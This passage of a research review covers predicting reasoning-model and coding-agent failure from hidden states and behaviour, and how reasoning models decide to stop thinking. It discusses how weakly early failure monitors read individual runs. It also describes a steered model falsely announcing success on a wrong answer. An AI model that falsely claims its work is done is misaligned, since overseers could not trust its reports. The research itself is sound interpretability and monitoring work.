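To measure the two parts separately, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues needed repeated attempts at the same task. They used about 80,000 runs of a coding agent with three Llama models, 67,000 runs of another with a large Qwen model, and 6,800 runs by 17 models on LiveClawBench, a ten-domain benchmark. For the hidden-state tests, they reused the runs from *Latent Programming Horizons*, in which two open models made ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. In all of these collections, over 99.93% of the pairs of runs used to compute pooled AUROC came from different tasks or different models.

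A predictor based only on difficulty, measured by how often the same model's other attempts at the task had failed, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on the Llama runs. Published AUROCs for failure predictors that read the runs range from 0.85 to 0.94. Difficulty alone could therefore produce such figures, but this result doesn't show that it did, because a new task has no other attempts to consult. A predictor given only the task's text and the name of the code repository had a pooled AUROC of about 0.6.

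Next they trained behavioural predictors, which read things like message lengths, error messages and repeated actions. On the Llama runs they found:

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Short runs drop out of the later rows, which could distort the trend. But within-task AUROC also rose among only the runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Some information about the particular run therefore appears as the agent works.

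In the Qwen runs, however, within-task AUROC stayed at about chance, between 0.49 and 0.50, through twenty turns, while pooled AUROC was about 0.66. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the failures of stronger models were harder to predict. Within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures are noisy because the whole collection contains only about 1,000 same-task pairs, but a similar decline appeared between the smallest and largest Llama models.

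Existing monitors did no better early in a run. The researchers rebuilt one called Automata and got a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete runs, close to its published 0.799. After one turn, the rebuilt monitor's within-task AUROC was 0.507. Early monitors as a group scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

### Hidden states of the same agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether an agent's hidden states reveal trouble that its visible behaviour does not. They replayed the recorded runs through the two open models, cut them off after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns, and trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state at four layers. Within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. Only one combination of layer and cut-off gave a statistically reliable result, an AUROC of 0.551 for the Qwen model.

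The probes could detect signals that were present. They recovered a run's length and code repository almost perfectly, and they reached an AUROC of 1.000 when the researchers planted a feature that gave away the outcome. But on the Laguna runs, predictions from three measures of length alone beat the best probe at every cut-off in the pooled comparison, even though their AUROC was at chance (0.50) when comparing runs within the same task.

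This is good evidence against a strong early signal that a linear probe can read from one token. The Laguna data were sufficient to reliably detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, so a weak signal of 0.53 might have gone unnoticed. A different kind of probe might also do better. Boppana and colleagues found that single-token linear probes performed close to chance in places where an attention probe over all the tokens did well.

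### How good a monitor would have to be

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether a weak signal could still help decide when to abandon a run. They replayed the recorded runs under a fixed token budget, with simulated monitors of known quality that could abandon a run after five turns. On the Laguna runs, abandoning runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00 if the monitor made most of its mistakes on hard tasks.

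Difficulty was much more useful. With 2 million tokens, the Qwen model solved 53 tasks when they were taken in turn and 162 when they were chosen by their estimated chance of success per token. This probably also explains part of the high bar for monitors, because a policy that already favours promising tasks starts fewer runs worth abandoning.

The thresholds depend on the budget and the benchmark, and the policies used each task's average cost, which a real policy would not have in advance. The thresholds also assume that the monitor kills runs. A monitor that only flags suspicious runs for a person to review wastes less when it is wrong, so it could be useful at a lower AUROC.

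### The same test on chains of thought

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) applies the same decomposition to reasoning models. When a study has one attempt per question, there are no same-question pairs, so w is zero and AUROC alone cannot show whether the probe reads the attempt. David's study, where a probe reached 0.84 after four tokens, had this design.

Bulut first measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. For each of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the predictor was the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the predictor was a single right-or-wrong result. It still reached an AUROC of 0.873, which matches many published probes.

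For the more direct test, Bulut reconstructed David's probe on public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems, all by a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. After four tokens, the AUROC pooled across problems was 0.849, almost the same as David's. Bulut then tested how well the same probe separated successes from failures within each problem, using the 22 problems that had enough of both. These problems contained 94% of all the failures. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with an interval of 0.466 to 0.527, and it stayed near chance at all ten positions tested up to 512 tokens.

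The pooled score also fell, to 0.59 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens on. Bulut attributes this to traces of the prompt in the hidden states just after it, which weaken as the model writes. The reconstruction isn't exact, since David used a different model and Bulut ran the recorded solutions through a compressed copy of the model that wrote them. Still, it reproduces the original main figure and shows that almost none of that score reflects the attempt.

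A probe trained on all the problems together might miss a signal within individual problems, so Bulut also subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained again. Within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at four tokens and 0.556 at 32. Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, and three had a strong signal from the start (0.78 to 0.92). In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

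Bulut predicts that these controls would also substantially shrink the results of Zhang and colleagues, who probed intermediate answers within a chain of thought. This prediction is less certain than the finding about early tokens, because a probe has more to read once the model has produced an intermediate answer.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, support both parts of this. They sampled 32 solutions per question from four small models on three collections of problems. Probes that read the hidden states about 15% of the way through a solution had an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72 across questions, depending on the collection, but only 0.51 to 0.55 among solutions to the same question.

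They then trained new probes on pairs of attempts at the same question, one successful and one failed, at a similar stage. These probes had within-question AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.94 at the last stage before the conclusion. Part of this comes from the late position, where the text may already contain the result. An ordinary probe on the tokens just before the answer did equally well in some cases. On MATH with a distilled Llama model, for example, both had an AUROC of 0.87.

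Token probabilities show the same progression. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four measures of how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are. For all five models, every measure was better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at telling right answers from wrong ones on the same question. Information about difficulty appeared early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness appeared mostly near the end.

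Zhou and colleagues used early certainty to decide how many responses to sample for a question, and late certainty to weight the responses' votes on the answer. The method's accuracy was 79.54%, compared with 78.71% for a plain vote among 256 responses, and it used 17.6% as many tokens.

### A signal that remains within the question

One study did find an early signal about the attempt itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026; fourth version, November) examined Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. Ouro-RLTT runs 48 layers four times, and the probe read hidden states from all four passes. The questions came from a synthetic logic task in which the model uses given facts and rules to classify a statement as true, false or unknown.

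The probe read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer. Kirin used an automatic detector to exclude answers that had stated a conclusion by then. On the 412 remaining test answers, 45 of which were wrong, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, the probability the model had given to the tokens it wrote.

Difficulty accounts for much of that gap. On a second set of 1,164 questions, all requiring longer proofs, Kirin added six facts about the question to the token-confidence baseline, including its length and the number of reasoning steps needed. This baseline scored 0.681, close to the hidden states' 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline. The interval for that gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109, and whether it includes zero depends on how the software happens to divide the questions into groups. The baseline also has a slight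 unfair advantage, because one of the six facts is which option is correct.

The next test used pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline that used question features. The question's difficulty can't explain this result, because both answers in a pair share the same question.

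A later check of all 237 pairs in the second set found that the wrong answer usually came sooner than the right one. The probe was correct in 76% of the pairs where this happened and in 52% of the others. So it may mostly be detecting when the model is about to rush to a conclusion, which is a real property of the attempt and a plausible cause of errors.

The visible text contains the same clue. A simple classifier based on words and short strings of characters in those 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the 73 pairs. DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the purpose, chose correctly in 72%. The result also did not clearly extend beyond this task and model. The probe was correct in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and in 57% with a closely related version of the model, and both intervals include chance.

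### What went wrong in earlier versions

Kirin also documents errors in previous versions of the paper and in an earlier paper on the same model. Several would be easy to repeat:

- Rows built from the same source item ended up in both the training and the test data.
- A probe that compared two answers learned to prefer whichever came first, because the test always put the better one there.
- The "strictly pre-answer" test cut the text at the final-answer line. In 56% of the answers Kirin checked, the model had already stated the correct conclusion above that line.
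- On GSM8K, the cut came at the first appearance of the correct number, so the length of the text depended on the label.
- Many "wrong" answers on GSM8K were only unfinished. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448, 94.2% of the answers that software could parse were correct.
- The probe that was supposed to combine hidden states with simple features gave the simple features almost no weight, so the baseline had little chance to contribute.

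These corrections make the result that remains more credible, but they also show that a probe can score highly in many ways without reading the state of the attempt.

### Trying to use the signal

Kirin then tried to improve the model's answers by steering it with directions chosen in seven ways, most of them derived from probes. Other attempts included perturbing copies of the computation partway through, giving more loops to questions that a probe marked as hard, and training small add-ons to respond to a direction. None of these methods clearly helped. The most promising steering method raised the success rate to 47.9% on 12 test tasks, but a random direction of the same size gave 45.8%.

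Most of these tests were small, and Kirin suggests the changes to the hidden states may have been too weak. A probe was more useful for deciding which finished answers to trust. When the model could decline 30% of the logic questions, accuracy on the rest was 92.6% with the probe and 88.4% with surface features alone. That probe read everything up to the final-answer line, though, and that text often already stated the conclusion.

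He and colleagues had more success with directions learned from same-question pairs. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with them raised accuracy from 79.3% to 84.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH. The percentages fit test sets of 150 questions, which would make each gain about eight questions. They compared the steered model with an unsteered one, so a push of the same size in another direction might also have helped. These results are a reason to repeat Kirin's experiments with directions learned from same-question pairs, but they don't settle whether models use this information.

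### Controls for a probe study

The training and test data should not share questions. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compares the same probe trained with and without this precaution on two Qwen models. Sharing questions barely changed the probe's AUROC, which was about 0.81 or 0.82 either way, but it more than doubled one of the measured differences between types of failure, from 0.037 to 0.085.

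Testing a probe on questions it wasn't trained on doesn't remove the difficulty confound, because the probe can learn what hard questions look like in general. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) used separate questions for training and testing and still reported AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88 after 64 tokens. But it had only three attempts per question, and for most questions all three were right or all three were wrong, so we can't tell from its data how much of that performance came from the attempt rather than the question's difficulty.

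Studies therefore also need a difficulty baseline that uses everything available before the run starts, and they should report how much adding the hidden states improves it. When Subhnil and colleagues removed the influence of difficulty, length and three other variables from their probe's scores, its AUROC fell from 0.81 to between 0.72 and 0.73.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points over the strongest baseline, which was within the noise. They improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points over predictions from the text of the prompt. The paper's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, so its hidden states must encode it, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model. By the same reasoning, a probe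 may be better at predicting whether a model is about to stop than whether it is right to stop.

Next, a text-only baseline should use exactly the same tokens as the probe. Subhnil and colleagues built theirs from eleven features of the written reasoning, such as the frequency of sentences about checking or backtracking. It had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 on the two models, compared with 0.81 for the probe. They had decided in advance that a gap below 0.05 would not count as evidence that the probe used information from the hidden states, and both gaps were smaller than that. A text baseline is also useful in practice because anyone who can get the same warning from the transcript doesn't need access to the model's internals.

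Within-task comparison is the most informative control, but also the most demanding, since it requires repeated attempts at tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If the reference predictor scores each attempt by the success rate of the *other* attempts at the same task, its within-task AUROC is exactly 0, because excluding an attempt's own result gives every success a lower score than every failure. Giving all attempts at a task the same score produces the correct reference value of 0.5.

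Subhnil and colleagues restarted failed chains of thought from many intermediate points to see whether the model could still succeed. At a threshold of 0.5, their probe on the larger model missed 47% of the failures that remained recoverable throughout. It missed 81% of those in which a particular step had ruined a promising attempt, where a warning would be most valuable, and about 80% of those on problems that were out of reach from the start. A pure difficulty detector should catch hopeless problems most easily, so this probe was reading something else as well.

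Finally, the text should end before the model has stated any answer. A probe that reads a conclusion may be checking it, which is useful but isn't a forecast. Kirin used the longest opening in which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet committed to a conclusion, and chose it without looking at which answers were right. For agents, the cut should be at a fixed number of turns or tokens, since nobody knows when a run is a quarter finished until it ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the Automata monitor scored 0.630 when they cut runs at 25% of their final length, and 0.566 when they cut at a fixed turn that showed it about as much of the run.

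## What makes a reasoning model end its thinking

To find out what causes a model to produce the end-of-thinking token, researchers have to change the text the model reads, its hidden states, or the parts of the network that compute them, and see whether it still stops. A July 2026 forum post describes a study that does all three on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. Its author argues that the model stops when it has just written down an answer that matches the one it had already worked out. On this reading, nothing in the model measures whether it has reasoned enough.

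### When the answer is settled

The first step was to measure how long the model continues after it could have stopped. Each chain of thought was cut at many points, and at each cut the model was forced to answer with a cue such as "The final answer is". The sufficiency point is the earliest cut at which the forced answer is right and stays right at every later cut.

The second condition matters because a forced answer can be right and then change. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) describes a pie-chart problem whose answer is 107 degrees. Qwen3-4B's forced answer was 107 after 1,235 tokens, then changed to 106 and back to 107. It was stable only from 1,573 tokens on.

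The model can sometimes answer GSM8K's school word problems without reasoning, which would make the sufficiency point meaningless. As a control, the forum post paired each question with reasoning from a different problem. The accuracy of the forced answers collapsed, so the model needed the reasoning for that question.

The post gives two figures for how far into its reasoning Qwen3-1.7B settles on an answer to GSM8K problems. According to the summary, the model settles on its answer about halfway through for most of the problems it solves, while the main text gives a median of around 30%. Both could be true, because a median of 30% means more than half the answers are settled by the halfway point. But the author's remark that the remaining 70% is "largely overthinking" depends on the lower figure.

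Other researchers have made similar measurements with different definitions. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts the tokens after the forced answer first matches the final one. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) counts the tokens after the forced answer last changes.

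| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Qwen3-1.7B | Right answer settled at a median of about 30% of the chain |
| Brown and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Right answer settled at a median of 21%, among the 88% of chains where this happened early |
| Scalena and colleagues | gemma-4-26B | Largest jump in confidence at 13% to 23% |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Largest jump in confidence at 43% to 68% |
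| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | five models | 41% to 52% of tokens come after the first match |
| *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* | several models | About 50% of tokens come after the last change |

All of these studies found a long stretch of reasoning after the answer had settled, though its length varied a lot. Scalena and colleagues found that the length depended more on the model family than on the set of problems. More capable models don't necessarily stop sooner. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) measured how far into its reasoning a model first reached the right answer, and Qwen3-8B did not do substantially better on this measure than a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters.

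The answer also tends to settle abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call this point the commitment boundary and say the reasoning after it has little or no influence on the answer.

Their own test only partly supports that description. They slightly changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems, then made the model answer again. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes were before the boundary and in 95% when they were after it. With 50% changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. So changing half the numbers in the later text can alter the answer in more than a quarter of runs, even when the earlier reasoning is intact. The comparison is also uneven, because the model saw only the opening when the changes were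 before the boundary, but the whole chain when they were after it.

### Whether the later reasoning is wasted

These measurements all use hindsight. A researcher with the finished chain can find the point after which the forced answer never changed, and stopping there would by definition give the same answer. While the model is still writing, an answer that has stayed the same for a while may be wrong, and the model may later correct it.

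*VERS* (2026) tests how much later reasoning improves accuracy by letting a model think until its answer appears to settle, after a median of about 540 tokens. When the model then continued reasoning as usual, it wrote another 2,388 tokens on average and reached 53.2% accuracy. Ending its thinking at that point and letting it write an answer gave 49.4%, while returning the settled answer directly lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. Ending early reduced accuracy most on questions where the settled answer was wrong, where further checking could help. But the model did not need all 2,388 additional tokens, since a steering method reached 53.0% with only 588.

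*CALM* (2026) treated an answer as settled when two forced answers in a row agreed. On olympiad problems with a distilled Qwen model, returning the settled answer gave 46.0% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for the full chain of thought.

"Overthinking" describes a chain of thought in hindsight, once the right answer is known. A model that checks its work after reaching a right answer may be following a sensible policy, because it would also check a wrong one.

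### Tracing the token's score

Every layer of a language model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's hidden state separately. Each head and each MLP adds its output to the hidden state. The score that determines a token's probability is, apart from a rescaling step, a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state. Researchers can therefore split the score into the amounts that each component added.

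When Qwen3-1.7B produced its end-of-thinking token, the MLP in layer 27 of 28 contributed about 40% of that token's score, and the top eight components together contributed 71%. Most of those eight were MLPs, and attention heads added very little. The author calls these MLPs and the layers that feed them the termination circuit.

This kind of accounting favours late layers. If an attention head in layer 10 retrieves the decisive information and the MLP in layer 27 responds to it, this method credits the MLP. The figures show where the score comes from in the last step, but not which part of the network determined that it was time to stop.

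The end-of-thinking token's score stays far below what the token would need to be chosen, even after the sufficiency point. It then jumps in one step, rather than rising gradually, when the model writes its final-answer sentence.

Brown and colleagues found independent evidence for this in Qwen3-4B. At 17,899 points in its chains of thought on MATH problems, they tested how well the probability of the end-of-thinking token predicted whether the answer the model would give if forced to stop there was right and would stay right. The AUROC was 0.532. It fell to 0.507 when they compared only points with the same number of tokens so far, so the token's probability carried almost no information about whether the model could safely stop.

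They then trained the model to give this token a high probability once its answer had settled and a low one before that. The labels depended only on whether the model's later answers agreed, so a settled wrong answer also counted as a reason to stop. After training, the AUROC at equal token counts was 0.81 to 0.82. Among answers that were already right, the score also predicted which would stay right, with an AUROC of about 0.70.

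The training updated only weights in the attention layers, which suggests that the information was available and that the untrained model wasn't using it to decide when to stop. However, some of the improvement may come from recognising easy problems, because the test used one chain per problem, so every pair with the same token count compares two different problems. This doesn't weaken the result for the untrained model, because its score didn't reflect even the difficulty of the problems.

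Some methods for stopping models early rely on the untrained score being more informative. *ThinkBrake* (2025) ends the reasoning when the gap between the end-of-thinking token and the most likely alternative becomes small, on the assumption that this gap narrows as productive reasoning finishes. *SyncThink* (2026) treats a rise in the token's rank as a sign that the model is ready to answer. Such rules may still save tokens, but in the two Qwen models the score seems to depend on something other than whether the answer has settled.

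### Inserting an answer into the chain

The forum post tested what the score responds to by inserting the final-answer sentence from each chain, such as "So the final answer is 723", into the middle of that chain's reasoning. It then checked whether the end-of-thinking token became the most likely next token.

| Inserted text | Share of chains in which the model would stop |
|---|---|
| The model's own final-answer sentence, after the sufficiency point | 94% |
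| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The model's own final-answer sentence, before the sufficiency point | 16% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A random sentence that gives no answer | 0% |

The strongest evidence in the study is that changing the number in a concluding sentence nearly always prevents the model from stopping, even though the sentence still sounds like a conclusion. The right number doesn't make the model stop either if the model has not yet worked it out. The author concludes that the circuit compares the stated answer with one that the model has already computed internally.

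The model might instead compare the inserted answer with its own earlier text. By the sufficiency point, it has often written the number in its working, as in "12 × 60 + 3 = 723". It could detect a match by looking back at that line, without holding a separate answer in its hidden states. The number is less likely to be there before the sufficiency point, so this explanation also fits the 16%. One could distinguish the two explanations by inserting the answer only at points where the model can already give it when forced but has not yet written it.

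The model would stop in 8% of chains when the wrong answer is an altered number and in 19% when it is another problem's answer. If the circuit checks only for a match, these rates should be about equal.

Under either explanation, the model checks whether its answer is consistent with its earlier work. A wrong answer should pass this check just as easily if the model had settled on it before stating it. The end of a chain of thought is therefore evidence that the answer is consistent with the earlier work, which is much weaker than evidence that the work is right.

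Stating the answer can't fully explain why a model stops, because models often state a correct answer and keep reasoning, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' probe study. The inserted sentence is different because it explicitly announces a final answer. But then much of what determines when the model stops may happen earlier, in whatever leads it to write such a sentence. The author notes that nothing forces the model to state its answer early, and the experiments don't explain why it eventually does.

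Other models may stop reasoning without first stating an answer. *Concise-9B* (2026) searched chains of thought for explicit statements such as "the answer is" or a boxed expression. The model made such a statement before the end, and stuck to it, in only 30% to 61% of chains. The search would miss unusual wordings, and some chains ended only because they reached a 32,000-token limit. Still, the range makes it unlikely that an explicit answer is the usual trigger in every model. When the statements did appear, they tended to come late, with only 5% to 11% of tokens after them, which fits the forum study better.

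### Disabling and copying the decision

The author also disabled the four most important MLPs at the ends of sentences. Qwen3-1.7B could then no longer stop reasoning, although its reasoning stayed coherent and it predicted text about as well as before. Disabling parts of a network can cause general damage, but the text-prediction result suggests that didn't happen here. The same concern applies to the value neurons in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

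The result shows that the model needs these MLPs to produce the token, but not that they compare the answers. They could instead be passing on a signal computed elsewhere in the model.

The opposite test used activation patching. Copying the hidden state from the real stopping point into an earlier sentence boundary made the model stop there in about 99% of cases. The earlier the layer at which this works, the more it reveals about how the model comes to stop. At the last layer, the hidden state completely determines the next token, so copying it would be certain to make the model stop.

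Steering was much less effective than copying the whole state, and the best direction produced only about 20% of the effect. None of the many directions the author tried made the model stop at an ordinary point in the middle of its reasoning. Steering could change the decision when the model was already close to stopping, for example just after it had stated an answer, and strong steering could partly override the check on the number. The author infers that the stop signal is a complicated pattern rather than a quantity that can be turned up or down.

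*The Halt Vector* (2026) reports a direction that can be used to adjust how long a model reasons. Pushing the model's hidden states along this direction made it stop reasoning almost immediately, and pushing them the opposite way kept it from stopping at all. At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of the push and the length of the reasoning was −0.60, compared with +0.09 for pushes of the same size along a different direction.

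These results may be compatible. The forum study tested whether a direction could make the end-of-thinking token the most likely next token at a given boundary. Steering that continues as the model writes could instead make the model start its conclusion, after which the usual mechanism would end the reasoning. If so, the direction controls whether the model moves towards a conclusion, and the late MLPs then end the reasoning. Either way, the forum study's failure to find a direction in Qwen3-1.7B does not show that models in general lack one.

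### How a small model checks an answer

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model checks its own answers in a simpler setting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 28 from 20, 14 and 40 by calculating 40 × 14 / 20. The trained model always writes its attempts in the same format, marking each one "(this works)" or, for a target of 28, "(not 28)". The researchers could therefore look at its hidden states just before it gave a verdict.

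A linear probe on those hidden states separated right attempts from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Each MLP adds thousands of fixed vectors to the hidden state, weighted according to the input. The researchers then looked for the vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of the best matches were close to the model's representations of words such as "success" and "correct", or "failed" and "incorrect".

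Disabling the success-related vectors in the second half of the network lowered the model's confidence in a right answer, but it usually still wrote "this". Disabling the failure-related vectors as well had a larger effect, because an inactive vector in this model gets a small negative weight instead of zero. Multiplying a "failed" vector by a negative number turns it into a weak push towards "success", so disabling it removes some support for a positive verdict.

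The attention heads mattered more. In CountDown, the target is in the prompt, so the model can check an attempt by attending to the target. Lee and colleagues found 33 heads, out of 576, that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model had just reached it. Disabling all 33 almost always stopped the model from recognising a right answer. Disabling three of them, all in layer 17, worked nearly as well, while disabling randomly chosen heads did not.

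With those three heads off, the activity of the success-related vectors in later layers fell sharply, often to zero or below. This gives a plausible sequence of steps:

1. Attention heads in the middle of the network look back at the target number.
2. If the attempt matches it, their output activates the success-related vectors in later MLPs.
3. Those vectors make "this works" more likely, and the model goes on to close its reasoning and give the answer.

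Without the heads, the model rejected correct answers and kept trying. According to the paper, it continued indefinitely, but each test lasted only 100 tokens.

In a few examples, the researchers also steered the model with the probe's directions. In one, the target was 46 and the model reached 52, which it would normally have rejected. With steering, it wrote "Yes, we got it!", closed its reasoning and submitted the wrong equation. In another, the steered model wrote "Indeed" after a wrong total, but then wrote "No luck" and kept looking. The examples are hand-picked and come without a success rate, but they show that changing the model's internal judgment of its answer can make it falsely claim to have finished and stop reasoning early.

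The three heads explain only part of how the model checks its work. Other ways of choosing heads gave different sets that also disabled the check when turned off. The mechanism was harder to disable in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. Even with 351 heads off, it usually rejected the right answer at first and then corrected itself: "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The larger model apparently has other ways to check its answer, or can repeat the check using what it has just written.

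Lee and colleagues also point out that most tasks don't give the target in the prompt. To check a proof or a factual claim, the model needs knowledge that isn't there, and they only speculate that it would use similar internal states.

### Why the model writes "wait"

Many reasoning models often write "wait" when they continue reasoning instead of ending it. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for what makes this word more or less likely in an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model.

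They used a crosscoder to compare the distilled model with its base model. A crosscoder is a network that describes the hidden states of two related models as combinations of shared features, few of which are active at once. For each of the 32,768 features, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if that feature were set to zero just before the word appeared. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

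The features that promote "wait" were mostly active when the model was backtracking. Features that suppress it were more varied, and some were active when reasoning ended. One was active on the full stop at the end of a chain of thought, and another on the final answer in mathematical reasoning. So the model has features connected with finishing that make it less likely to reconsider.

The researchers then steered the model along each of the 100 features while it looked for three primes that add up to 100. Several features had opposite effects when increased and decreased. Increasing one of them led the model to write "I think this is the answer" and end its reasoning, while decreasing it led the model to write "Wait a second, hold on" and search for other possibilities.

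This test used only one problem, and at a strength of 1.5, the added vector was one and a half times as long as the hidden state. Many of the features that promote "wait" just made the model repeat the word. In a larger test on 100 MATH problems, the researchers steered with four features, one at a time, for the first 100 tokens. All four made the responses longer, by 21% to 45%. Accuracy stayed near its usual 81% for three features and fell to 61% for the other. The researchers didn't compare these features with random directions of the same size, so some of the extra length may just come from the model recovering from the disturbance.

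In *Oops, Wait* (2026), "wait" also has different functions before and after the jump in the answer's probability. The model usually uses it to extend or reconsider its reasoning before the jump, and to double-check or restate a solution it already has afterwards. Suppressing "wait" everywhere would therefore remove some of the reasoning that finds the answer, as well as the repetition that follows it.

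### Whether there is a general "done" state

The forum post examined the end-of-thinking token, Lee and colleagues examined the verdict "this works", and Troitskii and colleagues examined the word "wait". In all three cases, changing the model's internals changed whether it concluded or continued. In both the forum post and Lee and colleagues' work, a match between numbers mattered more than the amount of reasoning so far.

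Attention heads were essential in CountDown but contributed almost nothing to the end-of-thinking token's score in Qwen3-1.7B. These results are compatible if heads detect the match in earlier layers and late MLPs turn the result into a token. This would also explain why the forum study attributes most of the score to the MLPs. To confirm it, researchers would have to find the heads that feed the termination circuit and show that disabling them removes the difference between the model's own answer and an altered one.

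None of the three shows a general state that means "done". The forum post reports the same late mechanism in Qwen3-8B and, on MATH problems, in the 24-billion-parameter Magistral-Small. The mechanism is therefore less likely to be specific to one small model, but the tasks are still mathematics problems with a single short answer. An essay or a software project has no final number to match, so the model may stop for other reasons. Even in mathematics, the results could reflect a habit the model learned in training, where a boxed answer that fits the working usually comes just before the end.

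*The Lever Is Late* (OpenInterpretability, 2026), a small experiment on a coding agent, looked for a similar mechanism outside mathematics. It studied runs in which Qwen3.6-27B kept working and never called its finish tool. A probe on the middle layers could detect whether the task was done, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91, but changing that signal did not affect whether the agent finished. The decision to call the tool became visible only in about the last 12 of 64 layers. When the researchers copied hidden states from those layers of a successful run into the stuck runs, the agent called the tool in 5 of 12 cases, and in none without the intervention.

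The agent finished in 5 of 12 cases when given states copied from a successful run on a matching task. When given an average of the states from successful runs, it finished in only 3 of 12, which the paper does not count as a significant effect. A general "done" state should remain after averaging, but a difference of two cases is too small to rule out such a state.

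## Making models stop sooner by steering and early exit

Generating reasoning tokens takes time and money, so researchers have looked for ways to make models stop soon after their answers stop changing. Some use steering to push the hidden states towards the pattern they usually have near the end of a chain of thought. Others use early exit, where the surrounding software ends the reasoning when some signal passes a threshold. Both can shorten reasoning considerably, but early exit often lowers accuracy on hard problems, and some models continue reasoning after the software sends a stop instruction.

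### Steps and endings in the hidden states

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a chain of thought as a path through the space of possible hidden states. The researchers studied three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the ordinary chat model and DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model. The prompt told each model to label its steps "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and to put a marker before the final answer. They saved the hidden state just before each label and just before the answer marker, then trained linear probes to tell each kind of state from the rest.

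The probes recognised step 1 with over 99% accuracy in every layer of all three models. Later steps were harder to recognise in early layers, and accuracy for step 5 passed 90% only after layer 6. In the distilled model, the probe for the answer marker was over 99% accurate from the first layer, compared with 80% in the chat model and 93% in the base model. Probes trained on one model mostly worked on the others. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning training keeps the existing layout of representations and makes the ending recognisable at earlier layers.

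Hidden states may contain the step number for a simpler reason: a model about to write "Step 4:" needs the number 4, which it can get from the label "Step 3:" earlier in the text. To test this, the researchers used a looser prompt, and the chat model used another layout in about a third of its solutions. The original probes still recognised the steps in those solutions with an accuracy above 84% at the best layer, so the labels can't be the whole explanation. Still, a step number only measures the distance from the start, while stopping at the right time requires information about how much is left.

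The late part of the path also predicts whether the answer is right. The hidden states moved about equally far in right and wrong solutions between the first two steps, but further in right solutions between the last step and the answer marker (115.0 against 101.6). A classifier using these late states predicted correctness on GSM8K with an AUROC of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.63 using early steps and 0.65 using only the number of steps.

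The classifier reads the state just before the answer marker, when the working is finished, although Sun and colleagues describe this as prediction in the middle of reasoning. Each question had only one solution, so some of the AUROC could come from differences in question difficulty. The classifier scored 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU and 0.60 on GSM8K with the looser prompt, which suggests it depends heavily on the solution's format.

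For steering, they averaged the difference between the state before the answer marker and the states before the steps, and added a multiple of it as the model ran:

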